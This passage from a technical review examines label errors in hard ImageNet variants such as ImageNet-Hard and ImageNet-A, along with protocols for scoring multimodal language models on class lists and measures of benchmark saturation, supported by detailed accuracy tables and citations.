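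On new collections of images, the curve underestimates the strictest screens. A second way of writing f suggests why:

f = πc + (1 − π)d

Here d is the share of correctly labelled images that survive. If models almost never fail on correctly labelled images, d is close to zero and nearly all the surviving images have wrong labels, even if few labels were wrong at the start. Guo found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of its test labels are wrong, but about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest screens are mislabelled.

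Better filter models may therefore make the problem worse. Wrong labels cause 18% of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet, but 42% of the errors of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. The power law cannot hold for extremely strict screens, because with the values for added models it reaches 100% wrong labels when about 1.3% of the images survive.

### Audits of ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

A replay shows which ImageNet photographs a selection rule would keep, but it does not measure how accurate the released benchmark's labels are. The benchmark may contain different images, and people have usually removed some of the bad ones. The 41.4% from the replay does not estimate ImageNet-D's error rate, because ImageNet-D consists of generated images that people checked against their class names.

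About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so those labels can be checked against ReImageNet's annotations of the same images. Guo matched 5,646 ImageNet-Hard images to the original photographs, and ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 5,464 of these. For 32% of those 5,464, none of the labels ImageNet-Hard accepts matches anything the annotators found in the image. Taesiri and colleagues gave a lower estimate of 14.7% for the whole benchmark but did not describe how they reached it, so the difference may partly reflect a different definition of an error.

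The 32% includes only labels that were wrong for the original photograph. Some of the benchmark's images are corrupted copies, in which fog or noise may hide a correctly labelled object. These correctly labelled images are not included in the 32%, even if they are unrecognisable.

No independent relabelling covers the other half of ImageNet-Hard. Guo asked one volunteer, who did not see any model's answers, to judge 200 of those images. The volunteer could decide on 143 and judged 41% of them to be wrongly labelled. On control images whose labels were known to be right or wrong, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never rejected a correct one. Correcting for the missed labels raises the estimate to 0.41 / (1 − 4/14), or about 57%, but this correction is very uncertain because there were so few controls.

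The volunteer rejected 66% of the labels on ObjectNet photographs, compared with 34% on sketches. ObjectNet's photographers knew which object they were photographing, so many of the rejected labels may be correct but impossible to confirm from the picture. Only 32 ObjectNet photographs had a clear verdict.

ImageNet-A did much better. The same volunteer looked at 200 of its images, found 60 unclear, and judged 10% of the other 140 to be wrongly labelled, or 14% after the correction. This is similar to ImageNet's 11.1%, although the rate for ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes is only 6.5%. Depending on how many of the 60 unclear images have wrong labels, the share in the whole sample could be from 7% to 37%.

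Human selection may explain the low rate. The replay of ImageNet-A's rule left 24.1% of the labels wrong, but after applying the rule, Hendrycks and colleagues chose their final images by eye. AdVQA, a test of questions about pictures, gives similar evidence. It includes only questions that fooled a model and that human checkers judged valid. Annotators disagreed strongly about the answer for 10.5% of its questions, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary question set.

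Checking labels with models was less reliable. Guo asked two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge 600 ImageNet-A images. Both models rejected the label for only 4.0% of the images. They jointly identified one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer found.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* uses agreement between models in another way. GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer for 3,541 ImageNet-A images, and 14.80% of those answers contradicted the label. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, their shared answers were wrong 2.57% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to wrong labels:

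(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433 images

That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A, which the paper presents as a lower bound. But the calculation assumes that the two models give the same wrong answer no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. This is doubtful for images chosen because a model misclassified them, so the true percentage could be lower.

### Accuracy and rankings after correction

The effect of corrected labels on accuracy depends on whether the original labels still count as correct. Lenient scoring accepts the benchmark's original labels plus every class that ReImageNet's annotators found. Strict scoring accepts only the classes the annotators found and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. The table gives both scores for BEiTv2-L, the best of Guo's 103 models, on the ImageNet-Hard images that come from ImageNet.

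| Scoring | Images | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% |

Lenient scoring cannot lower a model's score, because it adds accepted answers and removes none. Strict scoring also removes credit for naming things that are not in the image. It turns 26% of BEiTv2-L's errors into correct answers (a gain of 0.26 × 35.7 = 9.3 points) and 13% of its correct answers into errors (a loss of 0.13 × 64.3 = 8.4 points). The net change is about one point, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 2.2, which includes zero.

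BEiTv2-L evidently earned many points by reproducing wrong labels. On the 697 images that show no ImageNet class, its prediction matched the original label 50.8% of the time. Some of these images may show objects that resemble the labelled class, but the model was also trained on ImageNet and may have learned patterns in its labels.

Beyer and colleagues found clearer evidence of such habits in pictures with several valid labels. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one valid label at random would match the original label for 29.9% of these photographs, but two strong models matched it for 71.1%. The models had apparently learned which object ImageNet tends to label.

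Models that weren't trained on ImageNet's original labels should gain more from correction. On ImageNet as a whole, ReImageNet's labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for supervised models and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models.

Correcting the labels hardly changes how the classifiers rank. Under strict scoring, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings of the 103 models is 0.93, so more than 95% of model pairs stay in the same order. The top ten models each move by no more than two places. Wrong labels are thus a bigger problem for measuring a model's accuracy than for choosing between models.

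Effective robustness is less stable, because a change of a few points can reverse its sign. With labels corrected across all of ImageNet-Hard, τ between the old and new values is only 0.51. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data moves from −5.2 points to +1.3.

The average for the 22 zero-shot models also changes from negative to positive on the whole benchmark, but not on the half that people corrected. On the other half, which the two language models corrected, it rises from +6.5 to +14.7. A zero-shot model had helped suggest the classes that the language models considered, which could have favoured similar models. However, the sign still changes when Guo leaves out the three models that made suggestions.

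### Hard images with verified labels

Wrong labels limit how high an accurate viewer can score. The original labels are all wrong for 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, so someone who always named an object in the picture would score at most 68% against those labels. BEiTv2-L scored 62.5%, which looks close to that limit.

Only about half of BEiTv2-L's 2,049 errors fall on the 1,772 images without a correct answer, so the similar totals are misleading. The other 1,000 or so fall on the 3,692 images with a correct answer, where the model is about 73% accurate. It also matches about 41% of the wrong labels. The 68% limit therefore applies to viewers who describe the picture correctly, but a model that learns the labelling mistakes could exceed it.

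Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, 42% have wrong labels. Guo's verified set contains 444 of the 5,735 images, for which both ReaL and ReImageNet list only the labelled class, so it measures the difficulty that remains without label problems. The table gives the average accuracy of the 36 models not used as filters.

| Images | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
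| All validation images | 79% | – |
| 5,735 screened images | 22% | 35% |
| 444 verified images | 44% | 70% |

The doubling suggests that bad labels lower scores on screened images, but they do not explain all of the difficulty. The same procedure on ImageNet-V2 left 265 verified images. The models averaged 45% on these, compared with 72% on the full set.

The 444 images are only 8% of those screened and exclude every picture with several labelled objects or a disputed label. They therefore show that models share errors on correctly labelled pictures, but cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are in ordinary photographs.

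In an earlier study, *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared 11 very different models and found that at least ten failed on the same 11.5% of ImageNet's validation images. They concluded that label errors increase this overlap but do not cause it, though the automatic software they used to identify label errors may have missed many that ReImageNet's annotators later found.

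In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five experts review every apparent mistake that one large model made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 turned out to be correct answers, unclear cases or problems with the label. The panel judged 41% of the remaining 378 to be major mistakes, which a person who understood the classes would find obviously wrong, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

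They built ImageNet-M from such cases, choosing 68 images on which several top models made major mistakes. It is much smaller than Guo's verified subset, but it provides evidence that the models' answers were unreasonable, not just different from the label. The relabellings confirm what each of Guo's 444 images shows, but nobody has measured how often people can name the objects without suggestions.

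## How to score multimodal language models on fixed class lists

A classifier such as ResNet-50 always picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a multimodal language model answers in free text. Its answer may be a synonym, the name of an object that has no ImageNet class, or a statement such as "I can't tell." Testers therefore need a rule for marking these answers right or wrong, and the choice of rule can change a model's score by tens of points.

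### One photograph under three protocols

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the common rules on the same ImageNet photographs. One photograph has the original label "breakwater". Their annotators labelled it "albatross" and "mountain", and OpenAI's GPT-4o called it "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. The three main protocols would treat this picture differently:

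- **Open answer:** the model names the main object without seeing a list, and software then finds the class name closest in meaning. "Seagull" would probably become "albatross", which is wrong under the original label and right under the new ones.
- **Multiple choice:** the model picks from the labelled class and a few wrong options, called distractors. Offered "breakwater", "violin", "toaster" and "zebra", it would almost certainly pick "breakwater", even if it would never have named the breakwater unprompted.
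- **Full list:** the prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model has to return one of them. If it still writes "seagull", exact matching counts an error.

Kisel and colleagues tested five multimodal models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of them against the original labels. The first three columns cover 31,250 images, and the last covers a sample of 625.

| Model | Open answer | Full list, exact match | Full list, nearest name | Four options, random distractors |
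|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 99.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 99.3 |

The fifth model, PaliGemma 2, cannot take a prompt long enough for the full list. It scored 37.1% on open answers.

The protocol affects the ranking as well as the scores. LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 by almost 3 points on open answers but trails it by 21 when it must return an exact name from the list. With four random options, all the models score above 99%, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

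Multiple choice also hides wrong labels. In 88 of the 625 sampled images, the annotators did not find the originally labelled class. GPT-4o still chose the original label for 99.6% of the sample, so it must have chosen nearly all 88 rejected labels, presumably because the random alternatives were even less plausible.

### Matching open answers to class names

The simplest way to mark an open answer is to check whether it contains the label. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) point out that this rule rejects "sofa" for "couch" but accepts "trash can" for "can". They compared it with three other measures on 13 models and ten datasets. One uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge whether the answer fits the label. Another measures how similar the label is to the whole answer, and the third measures how similar it is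 to the closest phrase in the answer.

The first two measures give very different results. On everyday objects and places, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 46.4% when its answer had to contain the label and 78.7% with Llama as the judge. On car and aircraft models, it scored 0.8% and 63.0%.

The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a judge that accepts general answers gives credit for replies too general to distinguish the benchmark's classes. For a photograph of a caprese salad, the judge accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce". Conti and colleagues found that asking for more specific names reduced this problem.

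Kisel and colleagues instead assign every open answer to a class:

class(a) = the class name c with the highest cos(e(a), e(c))

Here a is the model's answer, e is a text encoder that turns words into a vector, and cos is cosine similarity. The result is always a listed class, so the tester can calculate ordinary top-1 accuracy. But the method turns even a vague answer such as "dog" into a particular breed, which will sometimes be right by luck.

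The encoder used to match answers to class names can change the score. The same Qwen3-VL answers scored 57.7% with Sentence-BERT and 59.3% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Placing each class name in several short phrases, as testers do for CLIP, raised the second score to 68.7%, so the matching method alone accounts for a range of 11 points.

### Answers outside the list

Models sometimes give an unlisted name even when the prompt contains the full list and tells them to choose from it. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision did this on 26.8% of images, Qwen3-VL on 10.5%, GPT-4o on 5.3% and InternVL3.5 on 0.9%.

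About 35% of GPT-4o's unlisted answers used only words from one of the listed names, for example by shortening it. Another 3% matched a different commonly used set of ImageNet names, and in 6% the model declined to answer. The remaining 55% were other names. Unlisted answers were more common for pictures that contained no ImageNet class, where GPT-4o's rate rose to 16.4%. Some unlisted answers, like "seagull", may be reasonable names for things the list leaves out, though earlier papers call these answers hallucinations.

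Exact matching counts every answer outside the class list as an error. To correct this, evaluators can map those answers to the nearest class name, as they do with open answers. This helps most when a model often answers outside the list. It raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 9.3 points and InternVL3.5's by only 0.2.

Kisel and colleagues report that the mapping gave a correct class for 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's unlisted answers and 34% of GPT-4o's. These figures include pictures with no valid class, for which any answer counts as correct in their scoring. Without those pictures, the shares were 40% for LLaVA-OneVision (3,148 of 7,792 answers) and 23% for GPT-4o (334 of 1,427).

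Another solution is to prevent unlisted answers. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) calculated the probability a model assigned to each class name and took the most probable name as its answer. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 22.8% to 35.3%. Adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each name without the picture raised it to 47.6%. The method needs a separate calculation for every class, or 1,000 per ImageNet image, and it works only if the tester can read the model's probabilities.

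### Easy and hard distractors

The difficulty of a multiple-choice test depends on the number of distractors and how testers choose them. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used 26 options, one for each letter of the alphabet. Qwen2-VL scored 99.5% on ImageNet with four options and 97.4% with 26, so adding random options makes the test only slightly harder.

Similar options make more difference. Kisel and colleagues compared three ways of choosing distractors for a four-option test on their 625 images. The second takes the class names closest in meaning according to BERT, a language model. The third uses a confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier, in this case the supervised model EVA-02, mistakes each class for each other class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

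| Model | Random | Similar names | EVA-02's confusions | Full list, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |

Kisel and colleagues say that models score 10 to 15 points lower with distractors from the confusion matrix than with random ones, but the drops in their detailed results range from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision.

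Objects with similar names do not always look alike. For "lens cap", BERT gives "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out from a photograph. The confusion matrix avoids this problem because it records mistakes that EVA-02 made on images. However, the wrong options then depend on EVA-02, much as ImageNet-D's two-option test always offers CLIP's wrong answer. EVA-02 would be tested on its own most common errors, so the test could not fairly compare it with other models.

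Choosing among four options is much easier than choosing from all 1,000 classes, even with the hardest distractors. With those distractors, GPT-4o scores 16 points higher than on the full list, and LLaVA-OneVision scores 37 points higher. A four-option score is therefore not a substitute for accuracy on the full list.

### Batches, order and answer codes

Including the full class list makes every prompt long, so testers save money by sending several images in each prompt. Kisel and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy on their 625 images.

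| Images per request | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 64.2% | 27.2% |

Giving the models several images at once hardly changes the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, but LLaVA-OneVision loses more than a third of its correct answers. Part of the loss comes from an image's position in the batch. On 63 images, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was 55.6% when it received each image alone and 27.0% when the same images came fifth in a batch of five. Kisel and colleagues therefore gave LLaVA-OneVision one image at a time in their main tests, and gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL ten at a time.

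The order of images matters even for models that handle batches well. When all ten images in a batch came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. The models tended to give every image in such a batch the same label. A test script that reads images from one class folder after another could accidentally raise accuracy in this way.

Grouping images by class raised GPT-4o's accuracy on corrected labels by only 3.8 points. The model had presumably inferred the batch's class from the clear images and applied it to the mislabelled ones too. Those answers count as correct only under the original labels.

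Some testers ask for a class number instead of a name, which makes answers easier to process, but a model that recognises an object can still fail to find its number in a list of 1,000. Asking for numbers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points, Qwen3-VL's by 16 and LLaVA-OneVision's by 35, to 7.7%.

### Corrected labels and lenient scoring

Kisel and colleagues also relabelled all 31,250 images, an effort related to ReImageNet. The images come from 625 of ImageNet's classes, which exclude most wild animals. The annotators found several ImageNet classes in 37.9% of the images and none in 4.3%. The table compares accuracy on the original and corrected labels.

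| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 90.13% | 90.04% | −0.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (zero-shot) | 84.14% | 87.12% | +3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | 76.68% | +7.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.31% | 72.57% | +8.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.00% | 70.58% | +8.6 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.11% | 47.94% | +10.8 |

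The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-4o shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points, so nearly half of it came from the labels and the scoring method. EVA-02 had learned from ImageNet's training labels. On single-class images whose original label was wrong, GPT-4o gave the correct class 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%.

The corrected scores are generous in several ways:

- As under ReaL, an answer may match any class the annotators found, even one in the background.
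- Every answer counts as correct for the 1,345 images that show no ImageNet class.
- A dozen pairs of classes, such as "bookstore" and "library", count as the same class. This applies to the original labels too.
- Each multimodal model's score comes from whichever protocol suited it better, open answers or the repaired full list, and from the text encoder that suited it best.

Counting any answer as correct for images without a class makes little difference to the final gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, which would score 81.6% and 89.6% without those images. But it inflates the improvement from relabelling, because answers to those images that were wrong under the original labels automatically become right. The choice of protocol favours only the multimodal models, and adds 2 points to Qwen3-VL's score compared with the repaired list.

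The new labels also contain errors. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to review the images whose original labels had proved wrong. The annotators saw both sets of labels and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, without being told the source of each. After the review, GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%. Some of that rise may come from showing annotators GPT-4o's answers, but the rise also means that the first round of corrections had marked many good answers wrong.

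A small test suggests that the same problem affects the excluded animals. After an expert relabelled 159 photographs from four classes in the weasel family, GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, overtaking EVA-02's, which rose from 73.6% to 80.5%.

### The dispute over whether these models classify well

In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues concluded that multimodal language models were bad at image classification. GPT-4, with the class names in its prompt, scored 60.6% on ImageNet, while a CLIP-style model called EVA-G scored 79.2%. In December 2024, Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Choosing from 26 options, Qwen2-VL scored 97.4% on ImageNet and 86.9% on ObjectNet, while SigLIP scored 97.7% and 85.7%.

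Newer models account for part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, which was in the earlier study, and gave the same 26 options to CLIP-style models. Even with this easier protocol, LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.3% on ImageNet, 20 points below CLIP, so Zhang and colleagues were right about that generation of models.

The protocol accounts for the rest, which is easiest to see with LLaVA-OneVision:

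| Test | LLaVA-OneVision | SigLIP | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 random options (Liu and colleagues) | 94.0% | 97.7% | 3.7 |
| All classes, original labels (Kisel and colleagues) | 62.0% | 82.4% | 20.4 |
| All classes, corrected labels (Kisel and colleagues) | 70.6% | 86.5% | 15.9 |

The last two rows test LLaVA-OneVision with open answers, its better protocol, and use a version with about ten times as many parameters as the one in the first row. Although the larger version should do better, its gap is over four times as wide. With random options, the test is close to saturation. Liu and colleagues' result therefore shows that recent models had improved greatly, but not that they had caught up with SigLIP on the full task. Even with 26 options, Qwen2-VL was 14 points behind SigLIP on a set of 200 bird species.

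These results cover only models from 2024 and 2025. Kisel and colleagues wanted to test GPT-5, but problems with OpenAI's interface led them to use GPT-4o instead.

#### Missing names in models that see the object

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the low scores. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, far above the 47.6% they got from the model's own answers. The model had kept most of the visual information but often could not turn it into the right name. Its accuracy on a class also rose with how often that class appeared in its training data. Fine-tuning only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model raised accuracy to 85.7%.

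Liu and colleagues found further evidence that much of the problem lies outside the image encoder. They kept LLaVA-1.5's encoder and training data but replaced its language model, Vicuna, with the newer Qwen2. Average accuracy on four general image sets, including ImageNet and ObjectNet, rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. They then gave the two language models written descriptions of ImageNet photographs with the class names left out. Qwen2 picked the right class from 26 options for 90.7% of the descriptions, and Vicuna for 70.7%. So Vicuna lacked the knowledge to identify some of the classes even from text.

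The two groups disagree about the remedy. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding classification data to a model's training and report that doing so improved answers to questions about ImageNet objects by 11.8%. When Liu and colleagues added ImageNet data to LLaVA-1.5's training, the model's average on the four general sets fell to 68.6%, which they attribute to overfitting. They had better results with larger and more varied training data.

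A later approach leaves the model unchanged and puts example images in the prompt. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that multimodal models struggle when information about the examples is imperfect. In their method, the model guesses labels for the examples and refines them repeatedly. Multimodal models using this method outperformed CLIP-style models on open-ended classification. Scores obtained with example images belong in a separate comparison from zero-shot scores, because zero-shot models receive no examples.

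### Protocols behind scores on harder images

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of all possible classes. They did this before Kisel and colleagues ran their own full-list test, which Kisel and colleagues describe as the first with all of ImageNet's classes. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues sent images in batches and chose each model's prompt on a small separate set. The table gives the top-1 accuracy they measured, in per cent, with OpenCLIP H as a zero-shot reference.

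| Test set | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o4-mini | OpenCLIP H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 74.8 | 55.9 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 47.0 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 62.5 | 55.7 | 37.2 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 84.4 | 82.1 | 56.1 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.3 | 69.4 | 45.2 | 73.2 |

GPT-4o scores 7.2 points below OpenCLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 4.5 to 9.4 points below it on the harder sets. Most of its deficit is therefore already present on ordinary photographs, and these results give little reason to think that drawings or corruptions are especially hard for it.

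The reasoning model o4-mini, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, has low scores in the table. These may understate how well it recognises objects, because Ramachandran and colleagues found that its accuracy improved with smaller batches.

The highest ObjectNet score that Liu and colleagues report for a multimodal model is LLaVA-OneVision's 88.0%, but the model chose from only 26 options. This score is not comparable with Perception Encoder's 79.0%, which came from choosing among all 313 classes. The ImageNet-D scores have a similar problem because models chose between only two options.

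### Paired questions in NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) avoids class lists by asking questions with two possible answers. Each item has two similar photographs and two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the photographs. A model that always answers "yes", or that guesses from the question alone, gets half of the answers right but never all four in an item.

The researchers searched captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 had matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT used the two captions to write questions that would tell the photographs apart. Two people then answered each question for each photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which the two people agreed. The English version has 1,900 items, which make 7,600 combinations of question and image.

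The main score, group accuracy, is the share of items for which a model answers all four combinations correctly. Random guessing would score (1/2)⁴ = 6.25%.

| Viewer | Single answers correct | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |

The gap between people and o3 is 37 points in group accuracy but only 11 points in single-answer accuracy, mostly because an item counts as correct only if all four answers are right. If o3's errors were independent, it would complete 0.861⁴ = 55.0% of the items, almost exactly its real score. Group accuracy guards well against guessing, but single-answer accuracy is a better measure of how often a model is wrong.

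GPT-4o scores below the 44.3% expected from independent errors, partly because it tends to repeat an answer. When the researchers adjusted its threshold between the two possible answers in each item so that it gave each answer twice, its group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. A real user could not make this adjustment, because it requires knowing how the questions are paired. The gain still suggests that GPT-4o often detected the difference between the photographs but favoured one answer too strongly.

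The pairing also makes it harder for a model to score well without using the image. After training on half of the questions and answers without images, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the other half. On some earlier benchmarks, the same kind of training let it match LLaVA-1.5, which was given the images.

NaturalBench cannot replace a classification test because many of its questions are about relations, comparisons or directions, such as whether two people are looking the same way. It was built from pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 got wrong, although the paper says it targets no particular question-answering model. Many of the tested models use CLIP image encoders, so some of the gap between models and people may come from how the pairs were selected.

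### Specification of a fair test

A test that compares multimodal language models with ordinary classifiers on hard images should follow these rules:

1. Give every zero-shot model the same full list of class names, and publish the wording. According to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, SigLIP 2 scores 81.1% on ImageNet with the original names alone, 83.5% with clearer names and 85.0% when several phrases surround each name.
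2. Send one image per request. If cost rules this out, shuffle the classes and check on a sample that batches do not lower each model's accuracy.
3. Ask for a class name instead of a number, and map unlisted answers to the nearest name with one text encoder for all models. Publish the exact-match score and the share of unlisted answers as well.
4. Choose the prompt, encoder and protocol on separate images before the test begins.
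5. Use labels that people have checked and that include every listed class in the picture. Leave out images that show none of the classes.
6. Test ordinary images under the same settings.
7. If a model cannot take the full list, give all models the same multiple-choice questions. Draw the distractors from the confusions of several models that are not part of the comparison, and check that no distractor appears in the picture.
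8. Publish every raw answer, so that other researchers can score it again when labels or matching methods improve.

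## How quickly the new tests are being solved

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from almost zero in 2019 to 92.6% in 2025, while the top score among public classifiers on ImageNet-Hard rose by only about three points between 2023 and 2026. Whether either test is still useful depends partly on the definition of saturation, and the same test can be saturated under one of three common definitions but not under another.

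### Three definitions of saturation

One way to judge whether a test is solved is to compare the best score with the label ceiling, the highest accuracy a viewer can reach by naming only things that are in the pictures. Wrong labels lower this ceiling. Guo estimates that 36% of ImageNet-Hard's images are mislabeled, or 44% after correcting for errors the human checker probably missed, so the ceiling is roughly 56 to 64%.

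*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counts a test as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that measure, 27 of the 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used on their own models were saturated. A fixed threshold does not account for wrong labels. A model could reach 80% on ImageNet-Hard only by reproducing many of them.

Saturation can also be defined by human accuracy. By that standard, LAION-C was saturated when it came out, because the best models already outscored the best people. But models still had plenty of room to improve, since a model fine-tuned on LAION-C's six distortions averaged 87.7% across them, about 20 points above the best model without such training.

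Human accuracy is not a firm upper limit for models, because people also make mistakes that models avoid. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with participants who knew each question before they saw the picture. All eleven strong models gave the right answer to 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right. On questions that people got wrong and a model got right, participants agreed with one another 70% of the time, compared with 88% on questions that both got right.

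The remaining definition is based on whether the best models' scores differ enough to rank them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated if the top models are statistically tied and also close to the highest achievable score. A tie far below that score is stagnation, because better models may later get clearly different scores.

### An index of the spread among top models

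Akhtar and colleagues calculate a saturation index from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test items n:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE estimates the random error in the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the top five are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are clearly separated. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

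On ImageNet-A, for example, which has 7,500 images, two versions of Perception Encoder have the highest zero-shot scores in Bolya and colleagues' comparison, at 92.6% and 91.2%. The next three scores range from 90.1% to 90.5%.

- SE = √[(0.926 × 0.074 + 0.901 × 0.099) / 86.6] = 0.0427
- R = 0.025 / 0.0427 = 0.59
- index = exp(−0.59²) = 0.71

This is just inside the "high" range, but the result depends heavily on using the square root of n. The usual formula for sampling error divides by n, which would make R about 5.5 and the index practically zero, so the same five scores would count as clearly different. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to stop very large tests from dominating their results, but it treats a test of 7,500 images as if it had 87. When they used n instead, only 18.3% of their benchmarks kept the same saturation band (there are five). The order of the benchmarks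 changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

ImageNet-A looks saturated by the other two definitions. The best score is above both the human estimate and the label ceiling implied by the volunteer's check, each roughly 90%.

The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling rather than an independent estimate, so even five models tied at 40% get an index near 1.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only tests of language models. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. It affected 42.9% of the tests released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. When they analysed all the factors together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula,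 since having more items lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

Tests curated by experts were less saturated than other tests of similar age. Keeping the answers private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 tests had private answers, too few to rule out a benefit.

### Scores since launch

The table lists leading scores at launch and later ones. For ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, both from 2019, ResNet-50 represents the models of the time. A dash means that data is missing, not that nobody has tested newer models or that the test remains unsolved.

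| Test | Date of score | Model and protocol | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | Launch, 2024 | CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot, class list | 21.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-D | Launch, 2024 | LLaVA-NeXT, two options | 72.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-D | 2026 | Average of several classifiers, not a best score | 19.7% | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| ImageNet-Hard, whole set | Launch, 2023 | EfficientNet-L2, supervised | 39.0% | Taesiri and colleagues |
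| ImageNet-Hard, whole set | 2026 | Best of 103 classifiers, original labels | 42.2% | Guo |
| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half | 2026 | BEiTv2-L, original labels | 62.5% | Guo |
| OOD-CV | Launch, 2021 | ResNet-50, supervised, range over five factors | 69.2–78.7% | Zhao and colleagues |
| OOD-CV-v2 | Launch, 2023 | ResNet-50, supervised, range over six factors | 58.5–76.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| OOD-CV, both versions | After 2023 | – | – | – |
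| LAION-C | Launch, 2025 | EVA-G, fine-tuned on ImageNet, 16 classes | 67.5% | Li and colleagues |
| LAION-C | After launch | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | Launch-era model | ResNet-50, supervised | 0.2% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | 2025 | Perception Encoder G, zero-shot | 92.6% | Bolya and colleagues |
| ObjectNet, 113 classes | Launch-era model | ResNet-50, supervised | 36.2% | Taesiri and colleagues |
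| ObjectNet, 113 classes | 2025 | Perception Encoder G, zero-shot | 88.2% | Bolya and colleagues |
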